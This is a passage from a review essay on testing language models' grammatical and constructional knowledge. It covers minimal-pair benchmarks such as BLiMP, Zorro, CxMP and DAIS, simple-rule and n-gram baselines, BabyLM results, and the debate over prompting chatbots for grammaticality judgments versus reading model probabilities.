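For two sets of negation pairs, the listed rule is to choose the sentence without "ever". This rule can't produce the 100% reported for these sets, because both sentences in a pair can contain "ever". One of BLiMP's examples pairs the acceptable "Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches" with the unacceptable "Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches". The researchers presumably used a different rule. Even if accuracy on both sets were really at chance, the BLiMP average would drop by only 1.5 points, to about 82.9%.

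### Models that only count short sequences

The hand-written rules show what is possible in principle. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also trained two 5-gram models on the same roughly five million words of child-directed speech as BabyBERTa. One learned sequences of words and the other sequences of part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb". In the last column, a pair counts as correct if either 5-gram model got it right.

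| Accuracy (%) | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, tags | Either 5-gram right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.91 | 63.44 | 57.59 | 83.43 |
| BLiMP | 60.72 | 50.72 | 37.93 | 68.32 |

Simple counting can match a small neural model on many individual paradigms, though not overall. At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro paradigms and 23 of the 67 in BLiMP. But BabyBERTa's overall score was 15 points higher than the word model's on Zorro and 10 points higher on BLiMP, where the word model was at chance.

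The text of the 2023 paper differs from its own table in two places. The first error is minor: it gives 21 BLiMP paradigms instead of 23. The second affects an argument, because the text lists the word model's Zorro score as 78.91%, which is BabyBERTa's score, instead of 63.44%. The researchers cite the gap between 78.91% and the roughly 61% that a 5-gram model trained on news scored on BLiMP as evidence that Zorro is a much weaker test. With the correct score, the gap shrinks from about 18 points to two or three. The hand-written rules still support that conclusion, since the rules scored almost ten points higher on Zorro than on BLiMP.

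The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Tossing two coins for every pair and giving credit when either was right would score 75%. The combined result is eight points above that on Zorro and below it on BLiMP. The tag model's 37.93% is also misleading, because it suggests that the model usually scores the bad sentence higher. Pairs that differ only in "himself" and "herself" have identical tags, so the model scores both sentences the same and apparently gets no credit.

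### Do models use such rules?

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that nobody can easily rule out that models work by these rules. The rules had large advantages over a language model, because the people who wrote them had seen the sentences and the right answers, and wrote a separate rule for each paradigm. A language model has to use the same probabilities for every pair and isn't given the pair's paradigm.

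Some of the rules contradict one another. One binding paradigm pairs "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" with an unacceptable version that has "herself" instead of "she", and the rule is to pick the shorter sentence. In another binding paradigm, the rule is to pick the longer one. A model that generally assigns higher probability to short sentences would score better on the first set and worse on the second.

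The figures below compare the rules' scores with those of models on individual paradigms. They are percentages, rounded or truncated to whole numbers. The LSTM is the one from the 2018 study of nonsense sentences.

| Acceptable sentence | Change that makes it unacceptable | Simple rule | Rule's score | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Monica ever grin? | Monica should | First word is on the list | 97 | 2 | 67 | 98 |
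| Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad. | who for that | No "wh" word | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Nina has learned who most men sound like. | that for who | Has a "wh" word | 100 | 43 | 56 | 77 |

The LSTM clearly did not use the rule for the first set, where it scored 2% and the rule would have scored 97%. It probably scored low because its training text, Wikipedia, contains far more statements than questions, so it gave the statement a higher probability regardless of "ever". If so, the design of the pair hid whatever the model had learned about "ever". Superficial differences between two sentences can lower a score as well as raise it.

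The other two sets support the criticism. The LSTM got 97% of the second set right but only 43% of the third, which a simple preference for "that" over "who" would explain. On longer versions of the same sentences, its scores were 97% and 14%. Warstadt and colleagues use these paradigms to warn against treating a high score on one paradigm as proof of knowledge. The problem is visible because BLiMP includes both kinds of sentence, which is a good reason to look at scores by paradigm.

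A paradigm that a simple rule can solve can still be hard for a model. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, models trained on the speech that individual children heard did well on a set of "there is" sentences, which a rule can solve by looking for words such as "many" or "some". But they were near chance on agreement across a relative clause, where Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' rule scored 96.2%.

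The rules did worst on some of BLiMP's six subject-verb agreement sets. They scored between 50% and 74% on the six, whereas GPT-2 averaged 89%. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that a single rule, making the verb agree with the first noun, would be enough for all six. This is plausible because the subject always comes first, but their published rules don't demonstrate it. Four of the sets also place the subject right before the verb, so a model could succeed on them by remembering word pairs. GPT-2 did 22 points worse when an attractor noun came between the subject and the verb.

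A better test of what a model has learned uses sentences where the simple rule and the grammatical rule give different answers. Bazin and colleagues describe such an experiment by Aditya Yedetore and colleagues, who trained models on 9.6 million words of conversation with children and had them turn statements into questions. One such statement is "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike." The correct question begins with "Does", from the main clause, while a rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" A transformer followed the correct rule in 26% of cases and an LSTM in 15%, so at least some small models prefer a rule based on word order.

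Some newer studies use n-gram models to check how far local sequences can explain a result. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a test of polarity items in many languages, reports accuracy separately for the 4,356 pairs that a 5-gram model gets wrong. On those pairs, multilingual models averaged 85.7% in Czech and 94.2% in Catalan, so they must be using something the 5-gram model lacks. However, there can be very few such pairs in a language. The Chinese scores move in steps of 11 points, which implies that they rest on only nine pairs.

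*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares two small training collections, BabyView and TinyDialogues. GPT-2 scored about 32 points higher on Zorro's polarity items when trained on BabyView than when trained on TinyDialogues. A 5-gram count model showed the opposite pattern, so short word sequences don't explain the advantage. But it came mostly from pairs with "only" and "even", and the study does not fully explain it. The role of the "only" pairs is a reason for caution, because Vázquez Martínez and colleagues solved Zorro's "only" paradigm by checking whether the first word was "only".

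### LI-Adger and consistency across sentences

As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger, a collection of 519 sentence types. Jon Sprouse and colleagues took 300 of them from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's syntax textbook. Each type has eight handwritten sentences with the same structure but different words, chosen so that the sentences make sense. The collection has 4,152 sentences, far fewer than BLiMP, but covers 255 contrasts to BLiMP's 67. People rated the sentences by magnitude estimation, giving each a number for its degree of acceptability.

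Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and found that all the models trailed people by more than they did on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, did about as well as BabyBERTa when they scored it with SLOR. They conclude that if a good score makes BabyBERTa a model of language acquisition, it makes the trigram model one too. But the trigram model had learned from 100 million words of British English, about 20 times as much text as the child-speech version of BabyBERTa, so the result doesn't show that counting short sequences works as well as a neural network given the same input.

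The researchers then measured how much the scores varied among the eight sentences of each type. If a speaker responds to structure, sentences with the same structure should get similar ratings. To put people and models on one scale, they expressed every score in standard deviations from that judge's average. Human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type. For the neural models, the variation ranged from 0.451, for a BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia, to 0.554, for a large BERT.

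The models seem more sensitive than people to the particular words in a sentence. This is partly expected because a sentence's probability depends on how common its words are. The published human ratings are also averages over many participants, so if the researchers calculated human variation from them, much of the individual noise had already cancelled out.

The trigram results raise a bigger doubt about this measure. The trigram model was the closest of all to people when scored by log probability (0.331), but the furthest from them when scored by SLOR (0.599). The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the scoring formula. Low variation is therefore poor evidence of human-like grammar, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from a single test.

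LI-Adger, like BLiMP, comes from theoretical syntax, and some of the labels it took from there are doubtful. One source article treats "Sarah accurately counted the change" as unacceptable and "Sarah counted the change accurately" as acceptable, but people rated them 1.21 and 1.23. For comparison, "John tried to win" got 1.45 and "John tried himself to win" got −0.87. If the linguist's label decides the right answer, a model loses a point for preferring a sentence that speakers find natural. Researchers can at least use the ratings to find such pairs. They are probably a minority, since large studies have found that speakers mostly agree with the judgments in the theoretical literature.

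### BabyLM and the argument from success

The dispute over these tests matters most in research on how children learn language. Children reach adult-like grammar after hearing tens of millions of words, whereas GPT-3 (2020) learned from about 200 billion. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes BLiMP as still part of the competition's official evaluation, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) lists BLiMP's first author, Alex Warstadt, among the organisers.

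*What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) describes how researchers could use language models to test whether children need some advantage, such as an inborn bias or a certain kind of input, to learn a piece of grammar. Researchers can train a model without that advantage. If the model learns the grammar anyway, and has no other advantage that children lack, the grammar is learnable without the advantage being tested.

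Their example is a sentence with several embedded clauses, "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". Researchers could remove all such sentences from the training text and test whether the model still detects the error in "the girl live". If it does, learners don't need to hear these sentences to judge them. If it doesn't, the cause may be the missing sentences or something else that children have and the model lacks, such as experience of the things that words refer to.

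A model's failure would apply to children only if the model had every advantage children have. It is much easier to build a model that is worse off than a child, so Warstadt and Bowman conclude that "positive results from model learners are more meaningful than negative results". They also caution that people may still be born with a bias that learning doesn't strictly require, and that two systems that behave alike can work very differently inside.

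Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that this reasoning depends on the test. If a model can pass without using grammar, a pass is inconclusive. They are right, and their rules show that this can happen. But they also overstate the claim they are criticizing, as though success proved that a model has human-like linguistic knowledge. Warstadt and Bowman's main point is about whether something can be learned from a given input. That point holds if the test is valid for the piece of grammar in question, which researchers have to establish for each paradigm separately because an overall BLiMP score can't show it.

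Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also object that a final score does not reflect the order in which children learn. Children learn the "-ed" past-tense rule by about age three, when they know only about 300 verbs, whereas one neural model learned it from more than 3,000. A model could reach an adult score after 100 million words and still have learned quite differently from a child.

Clear successes at this scale have been rare. Warstadt and Bowman reported that models trained on 100 million words came within two points of people on at most two of BLiMP's 12 phenomena. Among the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed in 2026, the best total was 86%, from GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words. That is close to the individual human score of 88.6% but ten points below the majority figure. Models also often go through their training text several times, up to ten under the current rules, while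 a child hears each sentence once. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), the best model trained on dialogue scored 56.36%, against 72.16% for the competition's baseline.

Bazin and colleagues also conclude that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. Their evidence is uneven. The model ELC-BERT improved only from 80% to 85% when its training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. But for GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words, they report 81% in the main text and 71% in a table. If the table is right, GPT-BERT gained 15 points from the extra words.

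In their review, Bazin and colleagues mainly ask whether such models refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. This argument holds that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language, so they must be born with some knowledge specific to language. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM results don't refute the argument, because the models don't consistently reach human performance, but don't prove it either. For the sake of argument, they accept minimal-pair scores as a measure of grammatical ability. If simple cues inflate those scores, the models' real ability is even lower, which would strengthen the conclusion that the results don't refute the argument.

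A second conclusion depends more heavily on the choice of test. Bazin and colleagues argue that child-directed speech should help a model that learns as children do. But GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on both BLiMP and Zorro, whether the text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that the models and children must learn differently.

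The same review includes a contrasting result from PoSH-Bench, a minimal-pair test by Xiulin Yang and colleagues of the constructions that linguists cite in the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, such as forming questions. GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words of mostly transcribed speech and 49% after training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. With 50 million words, the scores were 69% and 57%. Bazin and colleagues mention this result and describe the overall picture as mixed. The studies used different training collections as well as different tests, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the test. But a researcher who looked only at PoSH-Bench would conclude that the kind of text matters a great deal, whereas the BLiMP results alone would suggest that it makes no difference.

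## Tests built on construction grammar

BLiMP used syntax textbooks to choose which phenomena to cover, and its labels mark only whether a sentence is well formed. Construction grammar, a family of theories that treats form and meaning as inseparable, leads researchers to build different tests.

### Patterns that carry meaning

Speakers understand from the pattern of "The more you read, the more you know" that knowing depends on reading, though no single word means this. Linguists call the pattern the comparative correlative. Its use of "the" is also unusual, because the word doesn't introduce a noun. Goldberg (2003) defines constructions as stored pairings of form and function. A pattern counts as a construction if its form or function can't be fully predicted from its parts and the language's other constructions. Words, idioms and general patterns such as "give someone something" all qualify.

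Generative grammar, the tradition that Chomsky founded, separates vocabulary from the general rules that combine words into well-formed sentences. Generative linguists also study meaning, but they hold that well-formedness can be studied separately. On that view, a model knows the comparative correlative if it can tell well-formed examples from malformed ones. For a construction grammarian, the model must also infer from "the more you read, the more you know" that someone who reads more than a friend will tend to know more.

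Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that tests based on strict rules misjudge models because language doesn't follow such rules. One of their examples is "X is the new Y". A rule that lets any noun or number fill the gaps would allow "Orange is the new black", which works, but also "103 is the new 101", which makes little sense.

### CxMP: what follows from the sentence?

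*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests nine constructions. Each item has a sentence containing one of the constructions and two possible continuations, only one of which fits the construction's meaning. The table lists the constructions, with names filled in, and the share of checked items on which most human judges chose the intended continuation.

| Construction | Example | What the continuation tests | Human majority (%) |
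|---|---|---|---|
| Let-alone | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Who is harder to help | 97.3 |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become. | Who becomes stronger, if one person works harder | 100 |
| Way-manner | Tom pushed his way into the room. | Whether he moved, and with effort | 98.2 |
| Causative-with | Lisa covered Emma with a coat. | Who provided the coat | 97.3 |
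| Conative | Lisa kicked at the ball. | Whether she clearly succeeded | 67.9 |
| Ditransitive | Lisa bought Emma a gift. | Who gave and who received | 100 |
| Caused-motion | Lisa pulled Emma out of the water. | Who moved whom | 97.3 |
| Resultative | Lisa pushed Emma awake. | Who became awake | 99.1 |
| Intransitive-motion | Lisa ran into Emma. | Who moved | 99.1 |

A full let-alone item has two kinds of continuation, and Oba and Sugawara repeat both with the names switched:

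| First sentence | Fits | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa. | Helping Lisa is more difficult than helping Emma. |
| He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Lisa is easier than helping Emma. | Helping Emma is easier than helping Lisa. |
| He can't help Emma, let alone Lisa. | Helping Lisa is more difficult than helping Emma. | Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa. |
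| He can't help Emma, let alone Lisa. | Helping Emma is easier than helping Lisa. | Helping Lisa is easier than helping Emma. |

Every sentence here is grammatical, so a preference for well-formed sentences doesn't help a model choose the right continuation. The model gets a row right if it gives the first sentence a higher average log probability per token when paired with the fitting continuation than with the unfitting one. Switching the names detects models that ignore the first sentence. A model that always gave "Helping Emma is more difficult" the higher score would get the first row right and the third wrong.

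Oba and Sugawara wrote templates and had GPT-5 fill the slots. They then used a language model to discard unacceptable sentences and mismatched continuations, which left about 43,000 pairs. In a human check that cost £252 before platform fees, 168 native English speakers judged 896 pairs, with three people judging each pair. The majority chose the intended continuation for 96.65% of the pairs.

The conative is the exception. Under the theory, "kicked at the ball" leaves the outcome open, so the intended answer is that Lisa's success is "unclear". All three judges agreed on only 45% of the conative pairs, half of which used an ordinary "kicked the ball" for comparison. A model's score on this construction may therefore depend more on whether its answers match the theory's definition than on whether it understands the sentence as speakers do. The conative and way-manner were also the only two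 constructions on which Pythia models' scores did not rise consistently with model size.

The models ranged from ones trained on 10 million words to GPT-5. The smallest scored near chance. Four medium-sized models also did poorly: GPT-2-medium scored 53.7%, Pythia-410m 54.4%, RoBERTa-base 57.3% and RoBERTa-large 67.4%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some constructions. Extra training in following instructions raised the Llama models' scores on patterns such as the ditransitive but lowered them on let-alone and the comparative correlative.

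GPT-5 did well on most constructions, and Oba and Sugawara treat its score as an approximate upper bound. But GPT-5 also wrote the items, so the score probably overstates its ability.

Oba and Sugawara also replaced the content words with invented ones to see whether Llama 3.1 70B could work out the meaning from the pattern alone. Its scores dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. Oba and Sugawara contrast this with human performance, but the human evidence comes from a 2006 experiment with different materials, so the size of the gap between the model and humans is unknown.

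### The comparative correlative in 2022 and since

CxMP took its comparative correlative items from an earlier design by Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022). In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, they tested separately whether BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa recognised the pattern and whether the models could use its meaning.

The researchers saw no obvious way to make ordinary minimal pairs to test recognition, so they reordered the words. For example, they changed "The harder the two cats fight", which can begin a comparative correlative, to "The harder two fight the cats", which can't on its most natural reading. They trained a probe to tell the two apart from each model's vectors. They also collected real sentences from the web, and saved labour by labelling part-of-speech sequences instead of individual sentences. On the real sentences, the probe's accuracy was at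 least 80% from the middle layers onwards for all three models.

The meaning test gave the model two statements, such as "The stronger you are, the faster you are" and "The weaker you are, the slower you are", then added that Terry is stronger than John. The model had to choose between "faster" and "slower" to describe Terry. The large BERT was right 37% of the time, or 67% when the researchers swapped the first two statements so that the right word came later. When they changed the statements so that the opposite adjective was correct, the smallest DeBERTa chose the same adjective as before in 99.66% of cases.

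Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that no model was clearly above chance, but their figures for RoBERTa are higher than this suggests. To correct for bias toward certain adjectives, they divided each probability by the probability the model gave when the statement about Terry used an unrelated adjective. With this correction, the large RoBERTa model scored between 69% and 78% on three arrangements of the statements.

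The study's tests of form and meaning also differed in training, since the probe for form learned from labelled examples while the models were given none for the meaning test. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) describes a way to test form without a probe, by hiding a comparative word and measuring what share of the model's most likely replacements are also comparatives. This removes the training but relies on an automatic tagger, which may label a word as comparative because of the construction around it.

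Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, object more broadly that recognition tests can confirm a construction that doesn't exist. They invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction" and asked GPT-4 to pick three examples of each from six sentences. All six sentences had the same construction, such as the passive, yet GPT-4 sorted them with 90% to 95% consistency whatever the name. A linguist who believed in the invented construction would have taken this consistency as proof that it exists.

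The objection is sound in principle, but that figure should be compared with a baseline. If each prompt drew six of 100 sentences at random, any given pair would appear together only about 0.3 times on average in 100 prompts. Most pairs that appeared together at all would do so only once, and so could not show inconsistency.

Larger models have since done much better on meaning. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) gave models a sentence and asked whether a second one followed from it. With the best prompt, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right at least 88% of the time on each of eight constructions. The comparative correlative was among its weakest constructions.

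### DAIS: preferences instead of errors

English speakers can say "Ava gave him something" or "Ava gave something to him". Linguists call this choice the dative alternation and the first version the double-object construction. They have traditionally sorted verbs into those that allow both versions and those that allow only the second, such as "say". A minimal-pair test could use this classification to mark "Ava said him something" as wrong.

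Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, measured people's preferences instead. Their dataset, DAIS, covers 200 verbs, half from each traditional class. They combined each verb with five recipients, from "him" to "a man from work", and five things to give, making 5,000 sentence pairs. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,011 people moved a slider towards the version they preferred, or left it in the middle if the two were about the same. This produced 50,136 judgments, about ten per pair.

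Ratings for the two classes of verb overlapped considerably. People even rated the double-object version higher for "non-alternating" verbs with a short pronoun than for "alternating" verbs with a long phrase like "a man from work". A yes-or-no label for each verb would not have captured this overlap.

With no wrong sentence, there is no accuracy to report. Hawkins and colleagues calculated how strongly each model preferred the double-object version:

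$$\text{preference}=\log P(\text{double object})-\log P(\text{version with "to"})$$

They averaged this for each verb and compared the models' ranking of the 200 verbs with the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Two random halves of the human data correlated at 0.95, which is the most one could expect of a model. The larger of two GPT-2 models reached 0.73, ahead of an LSTM with more parameters.

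On a minimal pair, a slight preference earns the same credit as a strong one, but here a model also has to get the differences between verbs right. The ranking is more lenient about a bias that applies equally to every verb. A model that leaned too far towards the double object in this way would lose nothing, because the order of the verbs would stay the same. An average preference near the middle can also come from two groups of speakers who disagree. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that graded ratings do not rule out yes-or-no rules, since several such rules together could produce them.

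Authors still choose the verbs, and this affects the result. When the researchers used two GPT-2 models to predict which version speakers had chosen in recorded telephone conversations, both scored 93.5%, matching an earlier statistical model that needed 14 hand-annotated features. But "give" made up 42% of these examples, and the two models' scores did not differ as they did on DAIS.

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, used DAIS to test a model trained on only 88 million words. Across 155 verbs, its correlation with human preferences was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the smaller GPT-2. Models they then trained on text without dative sentences still preferred to put the shorter phrase first. This preference weakened as the researchers reordered more of the training text to put long phrases first. A model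 can therefore match some human preferences through a general word-order tendency, without having stored the dative as a construction.

### Why form and meaning scores differ

Tests of form and tests of meaning give different results for the same models, especially small ones. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 million words, in which "let alone" occurred fewer than 300 times. The models scored between 88% and 99% on three restrictions on the phrase's form, such as the need for a negative like "couldn't", but 4.9% on its meaning.

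The meaning test counted an item as correct only if the model answered correctly with the two colours in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. A model could score lower without having learned the opposite meaning. If "let alone" led it to choose the same colour in both orders, it would get one order right and the other wrong, and fail every item.

These items are also difficult for reasons unrelated to "let alone". After "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate", the model had to infer that the red crate was heavier, though colour has nothing to do with weight. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses more natural items, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". Each is followed by a statement, in this case that lifting the tiny rock is easier, or harder, than lifting the huge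 one.

General knowledge already favours "easier", so the researchers measured how much "let alone" added. They counted an item as correct only if the preference for "easier" was stronger than in the same sentence with "or":

$$\log\frac{P(\text{easier}\mid\text{let alone})}{P(\text{harder}\mid\text{let alone})}>\log\frac{P(\text{easier}\mid\text{or})}{P(\text{harder}\mid\text{or})}$$

They tested 36 models on "let alone" and three similar constructions. A few models, the smallest with 400 million parameters, scored above 90%, while all those trained on about as much language as a child encounters failed. The 2025 study tested no models of intermediate size, so the successes can't confidently be credited to the more natural items. CxMP offers a looser comparison. Its let-alone items also lack a natural scale, since the names give no clue about who is harder to help, and only the larger Pythia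 models improved much on them.

The gap between form and meaning also appears during a single model's training. Pythia-12b learned the form of these constructions well before their meaning. Oba and Sugawara found a similar pattern in the OLMo 2 models, whose BLiMP scores levelled off after about 50 billion tokens while their CxMP scores kept rising to the end of training.

These researchers test meaning because of construction grammar, but the theory doesn't seem to be what makes the tests hard. A small model came close to GPT-2 on DAIS, which comes from the same theory. Small models have trouble when they must draw an inference from one sentence to the next. Hu and Frank (2024) found in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that more demanding versions of a test lower scores most for models with fewer parameters and less training. Some of the gap between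 small and larger models is therefore probably due to the demands of the task.

CxMP has no control for whether a model can handle the same comparisons without "let alone". Researchers could add a simple one by replacing "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" with "Emma is harder to help than Lisa" and keeping the continuations. A model that still failed would have a problem with comparisons, not with "let alone".

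The best argument for form-based tests is that they require little beyond the grammar itself, so they work even for very small models and failures are easier to interpret. A model could fail a meaning test because of the construction, the comparison or the names.

Defenders of meaning-based tests can reply that tests of form miss some knowledge entirely. "He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" have the same structure, but the hammering made the metal flat, while the buying didn't make the apples fresh. Because both sentences are acceptable, a score for well-formedness can't show whether a model understands this difference. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti and colleagues tested models on 99 items based on such differences. GPT-4o scored 58% and o1, an early reasoning model, 46%, compared with 83% for a co-author who checked the items. Both models date from 2024, so current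 ones may do much better.

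## Asking a model for a judgment and reading its probabilities

Linguists usually ask speakers whether a sentence is acceptable, and anyone can ask a chatbot the same question. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tried this with three models and concluded that the models could not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A second group compared the probabilities that models assigned to the same sentences and found that the results largely matched human judgments.

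### Eighty sentences, ten times each

Dentella and colleagues used 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, to test eight phenomena. They put each sentence after the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" and repeated each prompt ten times, because a speaker who knows a rule should give the same answer every time. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they tested ChatGPT and two descendants of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

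Across 2,400 answers, the models were right 57.2% of the time. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty native speakers did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones. The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The other two can be calculated from them because half the sentences were grammatical.

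| Model | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | "Yes" to grammatical (%) | "Yes" to ungrammatical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 94.7 | 83.5 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 |

Every model answered "yes" more often to the grammatical sentences, by 11 to 18 points, so the answers depended on grammar, though weakly. A yes-or-no question measures both whether the model detects an error and how readily it answers "no" to anything. Because text-davinci-003 almost always answered "yes", it is hard to tell whether it detected the errors.

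The models also changed their answers, giving the less frequent one an average of 1.84 times in ten repetitions. Dentella and colleagues take this as a sign that the models weren't applying any rule, but they used the default settings, under which a model picks its answers partly at random. A model with a steady 80% probability of answering "yes" would still answer "no" about twice in ten. When the researchers counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" rose to 85.0%, so instability doesn't explain the low accuracy.

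People and models took slightly different tests. Each person saw sentences from only one phenomenon, so good and bad examples of the same construction kept alternating. The models received all eight phenomena shuffled together. People also had to press C for correct or N for not correct, whereas the models could answer freely and the researchers coded their replies.

### The same sentences by probability

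Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows the grammar. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the feature under test, and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability.

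Accuracy was at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another. One ungrammatical example, "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman was ...", lacks the verb that "the athlete" needs, such as "won". People did badly on these sentences too. In the 2023 data they were right 47.1% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

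Hu and colleagues also compared models and people sentence by sentence, using surprisal (negative log probability). The more surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the fewer people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because they pool grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If models and people both mostly separate the two groups, the correlation will be strong even if they rank the ungrammatical sentences differently.

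Some of the labels are also doubtful. The ungrammatical anaphora sentences use "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers accept. Participants fell into two groups on these sentences: one followed the labels and the other accepted every sentence. For adverb order, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which counted as an error. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's departures from the labels mainly to slips from causes such as fatigue or distraction, although they allowed for some variation between speakers. The consistent split on the anaphora sentences looks more like a difference in people's grammar.

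In the most informative part of their reply, Hu and colleagues still prompted the models but changed only the answer format, giving them the exact instructions people had seen, including the choice between C and N. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people when judged by the original labels, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance. For text-davinci-003, the free answer format seems to explain the bias but not the low accuracy.

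### Later replies

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, went back to the original question and tested two more chatbots, Bard and ChatGPT-4, on four of the eight phenomena in September 2023. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. Its accuracy was 93.5% on grammatical sentences, which implies about 67% on ungrammatical ones, where people did better. It also changed its answer between repetitions more often than people did (12.5% of the time against 9.6%). When Dentella and colleagues counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

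They conclude that larger models still don't respond to errors as people do. This fits the data for GPT-4 and that wording, although the sentences were already public and could have been in the training text. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of 2026, and none of these prompting experiments includes anything newer, so we can't safely assume that the weakness on ungrammatical sentences persists.

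The critics' objection that people can judge a sentence without a near-identical partner applies here too, so the near-perfect scores in the 2024 reply don't show that a model could reject a sentence on its own. But the task people did in the 2023 experiment was also somewhere between a single judgment and a paired comparison, because they saw ten sentences of one type over and over. Their accuracy rose with repetition.

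Another objection is what Dentella and colleagues call the "human-like paradox". If models have human-like language abilities, they should be able to do a task that works for people, yet the models' defenders call for a method that nobody could apply to a person. This is a good reply to the claim that chatbots behave like speakers. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a model's probabilities reflect grammatical distinctions, since that claim doesn't require the model to discuss those distinctions.

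### Prompts against direct measurement

The view that prompting underrates models rests largely on an earlier experiment in Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), which compared prompting with reading probabilities directly on the same material. To test subject-verb agreement, for example, a researcher can give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "are" and "is", or put the same phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would produce the same probabilities both times.

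Hu and Levy tested six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from the GPT-3 family. There were four tasks, and each had a direct version and three wordings of a prompt:

| Task | Material | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple facts, 222 news items | Probability of the real last word |
| Choose the more plausible word | 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an "arrow" or an "interview" | Which word is more probable |
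| Judge one sentence | 390 BLiMP pairs, 345 from a similar collection called SyntaxGym | Which sentence of the pair is more probable |
| Choose between two sentences | The same pairs | The same |

The direct method nearly always scored best, with a few exceptions in the first two tasks and none in grammar. Direct and prompted results also correlated less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction.

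The comparison in the third task favours the direct method. Under that method, a model passes if it gives the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one. When prompted, it passes only if "yes" is more probable than "no" for the good sentence and less probable for the bad one, so a general bias towards "yes" lowers its score. The fourth task is fairer because the prompt contains both sentences and the model has to pick the better one. Prompted accuracy rose on this task for every model that was above chance, but it was still lower than the direct score. The single-sentence format therefore explains part of the gap, and having to answer a question seems to explain the rest.

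Hu and Levy's experiment was limited to three wordings, with no worked examples. They also left out chat models, because OpenAI did not release their probabilities. Just before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary words for one of its other models too. Researchers who want to study a closed model may therefore have no choice but to prompt it.

### Knowledge and performance

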